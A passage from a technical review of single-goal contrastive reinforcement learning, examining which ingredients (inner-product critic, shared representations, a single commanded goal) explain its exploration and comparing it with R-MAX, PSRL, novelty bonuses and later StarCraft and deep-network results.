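Both groups of monolithic agents used the smaller batches, so it is fair to compare one goal with many. But the smaller batches, rather than the critic, might have removed the single-goal advantage. Each multiple-choice question had 31 wrong answers instead of 255, and each update used an eighth as many examples. The missing control is an inner-product critic trained on batches of 32, which would need less memory than the original.

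Mohamed and colleagues found related evidence using a method that rewards an agent for reaching situations where a contrastive critic predicts the future poorly. Their agent explored much better with separate networks for φ and ψ than with a monolithic critic. From this comparison, they conclude that separate representations are necessary for good exploration, but not that they are sufficient. The cause may differ from that in SGCRL, because this agent receives an explicit exploration reward calculated from the critic.

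The inner product may not be essential. On robot tasks, Mohamed and colleagues got the best results by scoring each pair of vectors by the sum of the absolute differences between their entries, a measure of distance. Their agent also explored much worse without normalized vectors. SGCRL has explored well both with and without normalization, though in different studies.

#### Does the critic simply judge actions better?

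Results in *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* (Singh, 2026) make it less likely that an inner-product critic helps only because its scores are more accurate. The study trained critics on fixed data, then tested whether they could tell a true future goal from an unrelated one and whether they could pick the best of several actions for the same state and goal.

Inner-product critics were much better at recognizing goals than at choosing actions. On eight tasks, they scored a true future goal above an unrelated one 96% to 100% of the time. To test action choice, each critic chose from 256 candidate actions in a two-dimensional problem where the value of every action was known exactly. The table shows the average regret, which is how much worse the chosen action was than the best candidate.

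| How the action was chosen | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Critic trained on rewards | 0.08 |
| At random | 0.57 |
| Inner-product critic, normalized | 0.64 |
| Inner-product critic, unnormalized | 0.98 |

The critic trained on rewards was monolithic, so a monolithic structure doesn't prevent a critic from judging actions well. Further experiments indicated that most of the difference between the critics was due to what they learned from, and much less to network size or the range of the scores.

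These agents could not collect new data, and the inner-product critics often made their worst errors on actions unlike those in the data. An SGCRL agent, by contrast, can try an unfamiliar action it overrates and add the result to its replay buffer. The error could even help it explore. SGCRL's advantage is therefore more likely to come from which places its critic leads the agent to explore than from accurate estimates of how to reach the goal.

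### A version without a neural network

Bastankhah and colleagues tested the role of the representations more directly with the tabular agent described in the previous section. It stores a vector of 16 numbers for each state in a lookup table and updates these vectors with the InfoNCE loss. The agent does not need to learn φ(s, a), because it already knows which state s′ each action leads to and can use ψ(s′) instead. It chooses actions with probability

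π(a | s, g) = exp(ψ(s′)ᵀψ(g) / τ) / Σ exp(ψ(s″)ᵀψ(g) / τ)

where the sum runs over the states s″ that the available actions lead to, and τ controls how random the choice is.

For example, suppose that one move leads to a state with a goal similarity of 0.9, another leads to a state with 0.4, and τ is 0.2. The agent chooses the first move 92% of the time. If training lowers the first state's similarity to 0.3, the probability drops to 38%.

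The agent considers only the next state, but the vectors carry some information about later ones, because training makes vectors more similar when their states follow one another. The agent also starts without random data, so this kind of exploration does not need the 10,000 random transitions at the start of standard SGCRL.

This agent explored effectively and learned to solve the Tower of Hanoi with three, four and five disks. The researchers then replaced the vectors with a table that stored a separate similarity value for every pair of states. They trained these values with the same contrastive loss and changed nothing else. The new agent needed about 100 times as many samples to find the goal, and its success rate stayed low afterwards.

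This test changed only how the agent stored similarities, unlike the test of the monolithic critic. It shows that contrastive learning alone doesn't produce efficient exploration in this puzzle.

#### What "low-rank" means

Bastankhah and colleagues attribute the exploration to "low-rank representations". The rank of a table is the smallest number of its rows from which all the others can be built by scaling and adding. If every similarity is an inner product of two vectors of 16 numbers, the table of similarities has a rank of at most 16, however many states there are. If each similarity is stored as a separate number instead, the rank can be as high as the number of states.

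Each disk in the puzzle can be on any of three pegs, so n disks have 3ⁿ arrangements. The table compares how many numbers each version of the agent stores.

| Disks | Arrangements | Numbers with a 16-number vector per state | Numbers with a separate similarity per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 432 | 729 |
| 4 | 81 | 1,296 | 6,561 |
| 5 | 243 | 3,888 | 59,049 |

With five disks, the vectors use about a fifteenth as many numbers as a full table of ordered pairs of arrangements, so they have to describe the puzzle compactly. They save very little with three disks. Because inner products are symmetric, three disks give only 351 different pairs, fewer than the 432 numbers in the vectors.

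Sharing may therefore matter more than low rank. When training changes a state's vector, it changes that state's similarity to every other state, including the goal. In the table of separate numbers, an update changes only the entries for pairs of states in the batch. The goal is not in the data before the first success, so no update changes any state's similarity to it. The implicit reward stays fixed, so visiting a state does not make it less attractive. This would explain much of the difference in samples regardless of rank.

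Theorem 2 also fits poorly with an emphasis on low rank. It assumes vectors with many dimensions, and in its final state the vectors for different pairs are all at right angles to one another. In 16 dimensions, at most 16 vectors can all be at right angles, so the vectors for the 27 arrangements of the three-disk puzzle can't all be.

Testing different vector lengths would distinguish between the two explanations. Vectors with 27 or more numbers would put no limit on the rank for three disks, but each update would still affect a state's similarity to the goal. If the agent explored just as well with these longer vectors, low rank would not be the cause.

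#### Are neural networks unnecessary?

The tabular agent is strong evidence that the basic pattern of exploration doesn't require a neural network, but weaker evidence about the robot arm. The tabular agent knows the result of every action, while the arm has to learn how its movements affect an object. The tabular agent also has at most a few hundred states, while the arm almost never returns to exactly the same one. A lookup table of exact arm positions would be nearly useless, because ruling out one position would give the agent no information about the position a millimetre away. Bastankhah and colleagues suggest that a network helps by spreading the fall in similarity to nearby states.

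The researchers also gave the tabular agent a favourable start by building every state's vector from the same random vector plus a little noise. In standard SGCRL, the untrained network has to produce this initial similarity. So in the robot tasks, the network may do two jobs that the researchers either avoided or did by hand in the tabular experiments.

### The data the agent learns from

Giving the agent a single goal affects which states it visits, and so what its critic learns. To isolate this effect, Bastankhah and colleagues compared two tabular agents in the four-room maze. The first, described in the previous section, pursued an unreachable goal and avoided two small patches that started out unlike that goal. The second started with the same representations but pursued a new random vector in each episode.

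The random-goal agent did visit the patches. With random goals, similarity to the unreachable goal never fell to zero across the maze, even after training had converged, whereas it did for the single-goal agent. The random-goal agent's behaviour was more varied, but it often got stuck in small areas where similarity had stayed slightly higher than in the surroundings.

The critic's updates can explain this difference. As the previous section described, an update lowers goal similarities that are below a weighted average over the batch and raises those above it. Suppose half the states in a batch come from an old room with a similarity of 0.2 and half from a newer room with a similarity of 0.3. The average is 0.25, so the old room's similarity falls. If a third of the batch instead comes from patches with a similarity of zero, and the rest is split evenly between the two rooms, the average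 is about 0.17 and the old room's similarity rises slightly. The random-goal agent visits the patches, and the data it collects there stop familiar rooms from becoming less attractive.

The advantage of a single goal doesn't depend on the artificial random goals used in this experiment. Those goals were arbitrary vectors that need not match any place in the maze, and an agent that pursued real positions might have explored better. But Liu and colleagues' multi-goal agents pursued real goals and also did worse than SGCRL.

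#### Learning from another agent's data

Bastankhah and colleagues also tested whether an SGCRL agent has to collect its own data. In a yoked experiment, they trained agents on the experience of another agent running in parallel. The other agent used either SGCRL with a different random start or one of two classical exploration algorithms, R-MAX and PSRL.

The yoked agent learned to reach the goal consistently when trained on data from another SGCRL agent, but reached it unreliably when trained on data from R-MAX or PSRL. An SGCRL agent can therefore learn the task without choosing any of its own training actions, as long as the data come from an agent that explores the same way.

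The experiment is less informative about exploration itself, because the yoked agent never chooses where to explore during training. The agent's success rate measures how useful each data set was for learning to reach the goal. The data sets may have differed in which states they covered before the first success and in how often a successful route recurred afterwards.

### Training the actor on one goal or many

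SGCRL commands one goal but trains its actor on many achieved goals. Another possible explanation for its success is overfitting. If the agent collects all its data while pursuing s*, its policy might become specialized in reaching s* at the expense of other goals. An agent that practises many goals would then perform worse on s* only because it was less specialized.

Liu and colleagues tested this on the bin task by varying the goals used for data collection and for training the actor.

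| Goals commanded during data collection | Actor trained on achieved goals | Actor trained on s* alone |
|---|---|---|
| One hard goal | Best (standard SGCRL) | Worse than standard SGCRL |
| A range of goals | Worse than standard SGCRL | Slightly better than with achieved goals |

Training the actor on s* alone made the single-goal agents worse, which is evidence that specialization doesn't explain SGCRL's success. The same change helped the multi-goal agents only slightly, so their lack of specialization can't explain much of the gap. Trained SGCRL agents can also reach easier goals, which is further evidence against overfitting.

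The theory does not fully explain this result. Theorem 1 describes an actor that maximizes φ(s, a)ᵀψ(s*), and an actor trained on s* alone does this more directly than the standard one. If only the implicit reward mattered, it should have explored at least as well. Training on achieved goals must therefore also help exploration, at least on the bin task. It may teach the actor to control the arm and the block, which it needs to do before it can reach the states that look like the goal.

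### The starting representations

SGCRL's exploration also depends on its initial representations. If the only route to a real goal had gone through the two patches the tabular agent avoided, the agent could have failed to reach the goal for thousands of episodes.

Theorem 2 suggests that the starting point could matter even more than this. Each update divides the shared goal similarity c by a number greater than 1, which moves c towards zero whether it is positive or negative. Visited states would therefore become less attractive than new ones if every state started with a similarity of 0.9, but more attractive if every state started at −0.9, and in that case the agent would tend to stay in familiar places.

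If the vectors started in independent random directions, they would have no shared similarity to lose. In 16 dimensions, their similarities to the goal would vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.25. The agent would at first prefer some states to others by chance, with no general preference for states it had not visited.

In the neural-network experiments, goal similarity did start high, probably because an untrained network gives similar outputs for most inputs. Whether it starts high may depend on the network's design, its starting weights and how unusual the goal observation is. Liu and colleagues trained five agents per task with different starting weights, and all of them learned, so ordinary variation in the weights doesn't seem to be a problem. But those agents all had the same type of network, so the robot results don't show how the algorithm would behave if the goal's representation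 started far from the others.

| Ingredient | Test | Result | Confidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive learning rule | SAC and RIS with the same goal | Rarely reached the goal, except RIS in the maze | Moderate, because the agents differed in several ways |
| Inner-product critic | Monolithic critic on two arm tasks | A single goal no longer helped | Moderate, because the batches were also smaller |
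| Vectors instead of separate similarities | Lookup-table agent | About 100 times as many samples and low final success | High in small puzzles |
| Low rank | No test of different vector lengths | Unknown | Low |
| Neural network | Tabular agent with known dynamics | Explored without a network | Low in small tasks, but probably important for the robot arm |
| One commanded goal | Human-chosen goals and random goal vectors | Both alternatives did worse | High for the hard goals tested |
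| Data from single-goal exploration | Yoked agents | Consistent success with SGCRL data, unreliable with R-MAX or PSRL data | Moderate, because the test measured learning more than exploration |
| Achieved goals for the actor | Actor trained on s* alone | Worse performance | Moderate, because the test covered only the bin task |
| Goal-like starting representations | Patches that started unlike the goal | The agent avoided them | High for the tabular agent, uncertain for the robot arm |

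## Comparison with optimism, novelty bonuses and other ways to explore

SGCRL treats nearly every state as a possible goal at first, then rules out states as the agent visits them without success. Some much older exploration algorithms are designed to do this. Bastankhah and colleagues compare SGCRL with two of them, R-MAX and posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL), and conclude that SGCRL belongs to the same family.

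### Optimism and posterior sampling

R-MAX uses a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty. It builds a map of the environment from experience and assumes that any state the agent hasn't visited gives the maximum reward. It then plans the best route on this map, which leads to an unvisited state unless the agent already knows of something as good. When the agent reaches a new state, it either collects the reward or finds that there is none and corrects the map.

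PSRL keeps a probability for each environment that the agent might be in. At the start of each episode, it draws one environment according to these probabilities, follows the best policy for that environment, and then updates the probabilities. If the goal is equally likely to be in any of four rooms, PSRL picks one at random and the agent goes there. If the goal isn't in that room, PSRL won't pick that room again.

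Both algorithms explore in a directed way before the first success because they learn from visits that yield no reward. PSRL also needs someone to choose its initial probabilities.

Bastankhah and colleagues plotted how SGCRL, R-MAX and PSRL behaved at successive checkpoints in a small environment. SGCRL worked through the candidate states much as R-MAX did. Once it had found the goal, it returned there quickly, as PSRL did. Because the comparison is visual, it shows that the algorithms behave similarly but doesn't prove that they are equivalent.

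### R-MAX and SGCRL in a corridor

A corridor of five cells shows what the two algorithms share. The agent starts in cell 2 and the goal is cell 5. Entering the goal ends the episode, and for R-MAX it also pays a reward of 1. Both agents know where each move leads, as the tabular SGCRL agent does. (R-MAX normally has to learn this too.)

R-MAX assumes at first that either neighbouring cell would give a reward of 1, so moving left and moving right have equal value. If the agent goes left, cell 1 gives no reward, and the nearest unvisited cell is now cell 3, two moves away. With γ = 0.9, heading straight there is worth 0.9, compared with 0.81 if the agent bumps into the end wall first. The agent therefore goes back through cells 2, 3 and 4 to the goal, which it enters on its fifth move. An agent moving at random would take 18 moves on average.

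Each entry in the table gives the reward R-MAX assumes for a cell, followed by SGCRL's goal similarity. The similarities are invented but follow the pattern in the tabular experiments.

| Stage | Cell 1 | Cell 2 (start) | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 / 0.9 | 1 / 0.9 | 1 / 0.9 | 1 / 0.9 | 1 / 1.0 |
| Left end explored | 0 / 0.6 | 0 / 0.5 | 1 / 0.9 | 1 / 0.9 | 1 / 1.0 |
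| Cell 3 explored | 0 / 0.4 | 0 / 0.3 | 0 / 0.5 | 1 / 0.9 | 1 / 1.0 |
| Cell 4 explored | 0 / 0.2 | 0 / 0.1 | 0 / 0.3 | 0 / 0.5 | 1 / 1.0 |
| Goal found | 0 / 0.1 | 0 / 0.2 | 0 / 0.4 | 0 / 0.7 | 1 / 1.0 |

In both cases the high values shift towards the unexplored end of the corridor, and the agent moves towards them. After exploring the left end, the SGCRL agent in cell 2 compares a similarity of 0.6 on the left with 0.9 on the right. If the randomness setting τ is 0.2, it goes right 82% of the time.

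R-MAX rules out a cell after one visit, at least when rewards are not random. SGCRL needs many updates to do the same, so its agent would probably return to the left end several times. Once the agent has found the goal, R-MAX leaves the other cells at zero and plans a route on its map, while SGCRL, which has no map, raises the similarity of the cells along the successful route.

R-MAX's main weakness is that it treats every state separately, so in the worst case it has to search all of them. A table for the robot arm with 20 values for each of the hand's three coordinates and the object's three would have 64 million states, although many would be unreachable. SGCRL first succeeded on the peg task after about 2 million steps. It can't have ruled out states one at a time, so the network must have generalized from the states it visited to others.

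### What R-MAX guarantees and SGCRL does not

R-MAX provably explores efficiently. With high probability, the number of steps on which it does much worse than the best policy is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. The reading list *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis* places this result among a series of similar ones from the 1990s and early 2000s.

SGCRL has no such guarantee, even in its tabular form. Theorem 2 describes where goal similarity ends up if training continues long enough, but doesn't give an upper bound on how many episodes the agent needs to find the goal. Bastankhah and colleagues leave the question of a polynomial bound to future work.

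Any such bound would probably need a condition on the starting representations. R-MAX is optimistic about every unvisited state by design, while SGCRL avoids states whose representations start out unlike the goal's, as it did with the two patches in the maze. With τ = 0.2, an agent choosing between a patch cell with a goal similarity of 0 and an ordinary cell with a similarity of 0.9 would enter the patch about 1% of the time.

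Proofs about PSRL and optimistic algorithms often use a confidence set, a set of hypotheses that very probably contains the truth and shrinks as data arrive. Bastankhah and colleagues describe SGCRL's goal-like states as an implicit confidence set. The true goal always stays in the set in the tabular version because its similarity to itself is always 1, but the states on the way to it can drop out. If similarity reaches zero everywhere else, the agent walks at random until it happens to arrive next to the goal.

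### How long a random walk takes

Whitehead (1991) worked out how long Q-learning takes to first reach a goal by such a random walk. All the agent's values start at zero, and the only reward is 1 for entering the goal. Actions are deterministic and reversible, and no state is more than k steps from the goal. Except at the maximum distance, every state has the same proportions of actions that lead towards the goal, lead away from it, or leave the distance unchanged.

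Whitehead proves a lower bound on the average search time. The bound depends on P₊, the probability that a random action leads away from the goal, given that it changes the distance to the goal. The probability that it leads closer is P₋ = 1 − P₊. The bound grows exponentially with k, with base P₊/P₋, when P₊ is above 1/2, but only linearly when P₊ is exactly 1/2.

The table gives the average length of this random walk for an agent that starts 10 steps from the goal, with k = 50. It assumes that every action changes the distance, except that an agent at the maximum distance stays there if it tries to move further away.

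| P₊ | Average steps to the first success |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 100 |
| 0.50 | 910 |
| 0.55 | 1.1 million |

Whitehead argues that P₊ is above 1/2 in many interesting tasks, and gives the example of a robot assembling an engine by fitting parts together at random. Most of its possible actions would be useless or make things worse.

Whitehead calls the search time "moderately exponential" in the number of states. A two-dimensional grid has roughly k² states, so the exponent there grows with the square root of the number of states.

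### When Q-learning explores efficiently

Whitehead expected the result to apply to any algorithm that starts with an unbiased search. However, Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, showed that Q-learning avoids the exponential search time after a simple change to either the rewards or the starting values. Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, gives the exact results for deterministic tasks with n states:

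| Reward | Starting value of every action | Steps to reach the goal once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | 0 | At least exponential in n |
| −1 for every action | 0 | O(n³) |
| 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | 1 | O(n³) |

The exponential result is for the average search time in the hardest tasks. It assumes that the agent breaks ties at random, because with a fixed order of preference the agent could loop forever. The two O(n³) results are worst-case limits, and Koenig proves that they are tight, meaning that some tasks take that long. They apply to an agent that always takes the highest-valued action and completely replaces the old value at each update.

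The last row is the closest to SGCRL, since the reward is sparse and there is no penalty for each step. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent tries an action that leads to an ordinary state. The reward is 0 and the best value at the next state is still 1, so the action's new value is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The untried actions still have a value of 1, so the agent chooses one of them the next time it is in the same state. Once it has also tried every action in the next state, repeating the first action lowers that action's value to 0.81.

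Koenig proves that this agent behaves exactly like one that receives a penalty of 1 for each action and whose values start at −1, if both break ties the same way. Multiplying by γ in this agent corresponds to subtracting 1 in the other.

The standard account, in which an agent with a sparse reward learns nothing useful before its first success, therefore depends on the starting values as well as the reward. A failed episode changes nothing if the values start at zero, but if they start high, it lowers the values of the actions the agent tried and so distinguishes them from untried ones. SGCRL explores in much the same way, except that nobody deliberately sets its similarities high.

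These results cover agents that store a separate value for each action, so they don't show how quickly SGCRL explores. Koenig also points out that they don't automatically extend to environments with random outcomes, where a few unlucky results can make a good action look worse than it is. An agent that always takes the best-looking action may then never try it again.

#### Does a map help?

R-MAX plans with a map and Q-learning doesn't, but a map can't always prevent a long search for the goal. In their earlier paper, Koenig and Simmons describe a task in which any algorithm that doesn't know the effects of its actions in advance can need at least (n³ − n)/6 steps, or 166,650 steps for 100 states. Most of the untried actions in this task send the agent back to familiar places, and the agent can't tell from a map which ones will before trying them.

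In other tasks a map helps a lot. In a 101-state example from Koenig and Simmons, Q-learning with a step penalty can take 62,475 steps or more. A version that also builds a map and uses it to take the shortest known path to the next untried action never takes more than 3,974.

The tabular SGCRL agent starts with a correct model of where each action leads, so the lower limit of (n³ − n)/6 doesn't apply to it. If the agent had to learn that model, the limit would apply, and any worst-case bound would have to grow at least as fast as n³.

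### Novelty bonuses

Another way to direct exploration is to give the agent a bonus reward for reaching unfamiliar states. According to *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the most common bonuses depend on how many times the agent has taken each action in each state. A bonus of 1/√N after N visits, for example, falls from 1 after the first visit to 0.1 after the hundredth.

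Counting visits fails when the agent almost never sees exactly the same state twice. Random network distillation (RND) replaces the count with a prediction error. It trains a predictor neural network to reproduce the output of a target network whose random weights never change. The predictor trains only on states the agent has visited, so its error is small in familiar states and usually larger in new ones. RND adds this error to the reward as a bonus.

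RND is directed and needs no earlier success. Unlike SGCRL, it rewards the agent for reaching novel states even if they have nothing to do with the goal. Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober (2026), in *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, list two general problems with bonuses of this kind. The bonuses can lead the agent to a worse final policy, and they can make it chase meaningless random changes (the noisy-TV problem).

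#### The four-room comparison

Bastankhah and colleagues compared SGCRL with PPO+RND in the four-room maze. PPO+RND combines RND with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. It received both a novelty bonus and a reward for reaching the goal, with the reward weighted twice as heavily as the bonus.

The noisy TV's random number ranged from 0 to 11. In the maze with an unneeded third dimension, the start and the goal were both at zero in that dimension. The table lists coverage after 300,000 steps alongside the success rates the paper reports.

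| Maze | SGCRL coverage | PPO+RND coverage | SGCRL success | PPO+RND success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.90 | 0.82 | 98% | 90% |
| Random number in one room | 0.36 | 0.91 | About 90% | About 80% |
| Unneeded third dimension | 0.40 | 0.65 | Not reported | Not reported |

High coverage is a good sign only in the plain maze, where any cell might be on the way to the goal. In the other two, most cells are irrelevant to the task.

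The room with the random number has 25 positions and the number falls into 11 bands, so the room accounts for 275 of the maze's 371 cells. PPO+RND visited about 338 cells, so at least 242 of them must have been in that room. SGCRL visited about 134. If it visited every cell outside the room, only 38 of its cells were inside it.

In the maze with the random number, SGCRL still reached the goal about 90% of the time, so its low coverage there does not mean that the agent had got stuck. SGCRL and PPO+RND differed much less in robustness than in coverage, since SGCRL's success rate fell by about 8% and PPO+RND's by 11%.

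The result for the third dimension is harder to interpret without success rates. Bastankhah and colleagues conclude that SGCRL avoids exploring irrelevant dimensions, but the coverage figures support only a weaker claim. SGCRL's coverage of 0.40 is about 532 cells, and only 121 cells lie in the plane that contains the start and the goal, so at least 411 of the cells it visited, or 77%, were outside that plane. For PPO+RND, the figure is at least 86%.

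SGCRL may be less affected by the random number because its critic can learn to ignore it. The number is different at every step, so it doesn't help the critic predict which states will follow. A critic that ignores the number would rule out a position for all values of the number at once. With RND, a new value can make a familiar position look new again. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and the two algorithms differ in many other ways, including how they reuse old data.

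#### Choosing goals at the edge of what is known

Sotirchos and colleagues avoid a bonus by giving the agent subgoals at the frontier of what it has explored. In each episode, their agent first tries to reach one of these subgoals and then heads for the real goal. It scores the familiarity of a state and action as

F = 1 / (1 + 1/N)

where N is the number of times they appear in the replay buffer. The score is 0.5 after one visit and 0.9 after nine. The agent discards pairs it knows too well, and among the rest it prefers those it can reach fairly reliably.

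This method is directed and can work before any success. SGCRL also tends to explore outwards from familiar states, but it has no list of subgoals, no visit counts and no rule for when to switch from a subgoal to the goal.

### Exploration without a bonus or a goal

Two other lines of research describe agents that explore although nothing in their objective asks them to.

#### Policy churn

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul and colleagues found that when agents use a neural network to estimate the value of each action, a handful of updates can change which action looks best in a large fraction of states. States share the network's weights, so an update meant for one state also shifts the values in others. When two actions have nearly equal values, a small shift can reverse their ranking. Schaul and colleagues suggest that this constant change acts as a hidden form of exploration.

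Churn needs no earlier reward. When reward is sparse, the estimates are all close together before the first success, so churn may be especially strong then. But it is undirected, because the changes are side effects of training and don't depend on any record of where the agent has been.

SGCRL's networks also change with every update, so churn could account for some of its varied behaviour, but churn is unlikely to be the main cause. The tabular agent explores well without a network, and changing a room's goal similarity changes where a neural-network agent goes. The SAC agents also used neural networks and trained on the same tasks, but they rarely reached the goal.

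#### Greedy agents with memory

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained agents only to maximize reward, but let them attempt the same task several times and remember earlier episodes. They expected exploration to emerge if training also gave an action credit for rewards in later episodes.

Their two tasks were a row of three slot machines with different chances of paying out, and a small grid with holes to avoid and a reward only at the goal. The agent was a language model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict the value of each action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. They then removed the conditions one at a time. In the table, an agent that acts at random scores 0, and one that makes the best choices from the start scores 1.

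| Set-up | Slot machines | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| New task after every episode | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Very short memory | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| No credit for later episodes | About the same | 0.41 |

When all three conditions were met, the agent did better on the slot machines than Thompson sampling, which scored 0.61. Thompson sampling applies the same idea as PSRL to single choices. Without repetition or enough memory, the agent did no better than chance.

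The last row is surprising, because an agent that gets no credit for later rewards has no reason to gather information for later use. Rentschler and Roberts found that the agent's choices on the slot machines still varied at first and became more consistent as evidence built up. They suggest that when the evidence is weak, the network's output depends on small details of the record, which makes its choices look like random draws. They call this pseudo-Thompson sampling.

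This exploration is directed, since the agent uses what it remembers to decide what to try next. It can start before the agent has earned any reward in a new task. But the agent has to learn how to explore from rewards in earlier tasks, and Rentschler and Roberts collected all their training data with random actions. That works on slot machines and small grids, where random actions sometimes earn a reward. On the bin task, random actions had no successes in 600,000 episodes, so the training data would have contained no rewards to learn from.

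## Results in other tasks, and where the exploration fails

The original experiments covered three simulated arm tasks and one maze. Researchers have since applied contrastive RL to battles between teams, walking robots and towers of cubes. In at least one of these settings, agents also developed skills before their first success. But ordinary contrastive RL fails as tasks get longer, and many of the later experiments gave agents a range of goals, so they are weak evidence about exploration with a single goal.

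### Teams of units in StarCraft

*Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) applied the single-goal approach to the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from the video game StarCraft II. Each unit on one side is a separate agent that usually observes only part of the battlefield, and the team wins when every enemy unit is dead.

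Their algorithm, independent contrastive RL (ICRL), gives all the units the same policy and critic. The critic takes one unit's observation and action and learns to recognise what the whole team achieved later. As in SGCRL, every episode has the same commanded goal, while training uses achieved goals. The score is based on a distance instead of an inner product:

f(o, a, g) = −‖φ(o, a) − ψ(g)‖

Here, o is the unit's observation. The score is highest, at zero, when the two vectors are identical. Theorem 1 depends on the inner product, so the goal-similarity explanation doesn't automatically cover this algorithm.

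The table gives each method's highest average win rate over five seeds. IPPO and MAPPO are multi-agent versions of PPO, and both received a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise.

| Battle | ICRL | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines on each side | 94% | 36% | 0% |
| 8 marines on each side | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots on each side (2s3z) | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 95% | 0% | 0% |
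| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 100% | 0% | 0% |

MAPPO's 36% has a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, so it probably learned to win with only some seeds. On 2s3z, Nimonkar and colleagues also tested MASER and LAGMA, which use subgoals to deal with sparse rewards. Their win rates peaked at 1% and 0%. Researchers usually give these methods extra reward for damaging the enemy, so the comparison measures their performance without that help rather than the best they can do.

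Nimonkar and colleagues tried adding noise to MAPPO's actions, adding noise to its network weights and giving it a bonus for varied actions, but it never won on 2s3z in any of five seeds. Noise in the weights tends to push behaviour the same way for many steps, so it is close to the persistent noise that the original robot experiments lacked.

MAPPO did better in battles with random starting positions and unit types. With five units, it eventually won more often than ICRL, although ICRL learned faster and won more often with ten. Nimonkar and colleagues suspect that the randomness made the agents explore more widely. ICRL's advantage was therefore clearest in battles that a reward-driven team almost never won by luck.

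ICRL also depended on what its critic received as input. Actions in StarCraft are discrete, and the critic trained on the policy's probabilities for all of them. When the critic received only the chosen action, as is usual, the team never won during the training run.

#### Strategies before the first win

Nimonkar and colleagues watched saved ICRL policies play 2s3z. At first the units fled from the enemy and died at the edge of the map. Later they stood still and shot at the enemy as it approached. According to the paper, by 2 million steps the agents had tried several distinct strategies without winning. At 4 million steps they used two techniques familiar to human players: kiting (attacking while staying out of the enemy's reach) and focused fire (several units attacking one target). By 8 million steps they moved as a group and had begun to behave differently depending on unit type. IPPO's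 policies still behaved essentially at random.

The paper's win rates for this battle are inconsistent, which makes the timing uncertain. ICRL's win rate reaches 60% by 5 million steps in one graph, but only 33% in a table. The table also lists 8% at both 1 million and 2 million steps, and 18% at 4 million. These figures are averages over five seeds, so at least one run had won by 1 million steps, even if the run in the visualization had not. Kiting and focused fire appeared when the average win rate was already 18%, so these skills may have followed the first wins. The only specific behaviours that the paper appears to place before any success are fleeing and shooting from a fixed position, which are much simpler.

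#### A goal that registers partial progress

In these experiments, the commanded goal was for the enemies' total health to equal zero, and an achieved goal was their total health at some later moment. If the team reduces the total from 500 to 300, the algorithm can train on 300 as an achieved goal, and the networks may generalize from 500, 400 and 300 towards zero. The team gets no reward for lowering the total, but doing so brings it closer to the commanded goal long before it wins. IPPO and MAPPO received no reward based on this total.

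To test whether ICRL needed this help, Nimonkar and colleagues replaced the total with the units' full observations. They set every enemy's health to zero and took the other values from an arbitrary state in an earlier episode. ICRL did even better on 2s3z with this goal, so the researchers didn't have to pick out enemy health for the algorithm. But enemy health was still part of the goal and still fell gradually, so the test doesn't remove partial progress.

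A goal that recorded only whether the team had won would remove it, but ICRL could not learn from such a goal, because the method needs goals that vary while the agent is still failing. Before the first win, every achieved goal would be "not won", so the candidates in each batch would be identical and the critic could not distinguish between them.

A comparison of learning rules suggests that the choice of goal contributed to the results. Nimonkar and colleagues applied the same definition of the goal to other methods that also learn from achieved goals. The table gives average win rates on 2s3z.

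| Learning rule | 3 million steps | 4 million | 5 million | 8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRL | 3% | 18% | 33% | 82% |
| ICRL with a monolithic critic | 3% | 5% | 12.5% | 31% |
| Imitating its own relabelled episodes | 9% | 33% | 31% | 38% |
| Hindsight relabelling with a reward | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The imitation method was ahead of ICRL at 3 million and 4 million steps, so early wins in this battle don't require contrastive learning. ICRL overtook it later. The monolithic critic slowed learning but didn't prevent it. Hindsight relabelling with a reward never produced a win, so having a goal wasn't sufficient.

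### Deeper networks

The networks in the original robot experiments had only two hidden layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive RL networks with up to 1,024 layers. They used residual connections to make such deep networks easier to train. These connections add the input of each block of layers to its output, so the block only has to learn a correction to its input.

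They compared networks of different depths on ten simulated tasks. For seven of these tasks, the table shows the average number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near the goal. The ant is a four-legged robot.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, pushing an object (easy version) | 308 | 762 | 2.5 times |
| Arm, picking from a bin | 38 | 219 | 5.7 times |
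| Ant, "hardest" maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8 times |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3 times |
| Humanoid, no maze | 12.6 | 649 | 52 times |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50 times |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 | 1,051 times |

Wang and colleagues summarize the gains as 2 to 50 times. The ratio of 1,051 is large mainly because the shallow agent almost never reached the goal. Even with 64 layers, the humanoid spent only about 6% of its time at the goal.

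Performance often jumped at a particular network depth instead of rising smoothly, and the agents' behaviour changed too. The humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal with 4 layers, but walked upright with 16. In the U-shaped maze, humanoids with 64-layer networks struggled to get around the wall and often collapsed, while those with 256 layers learned to vault over it. Performance in this maze was still improving at 1,024 layers, but a training run took 134 hours, compared with about 3 hours for 4 layers.

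#### Better exploration or greater capacity?

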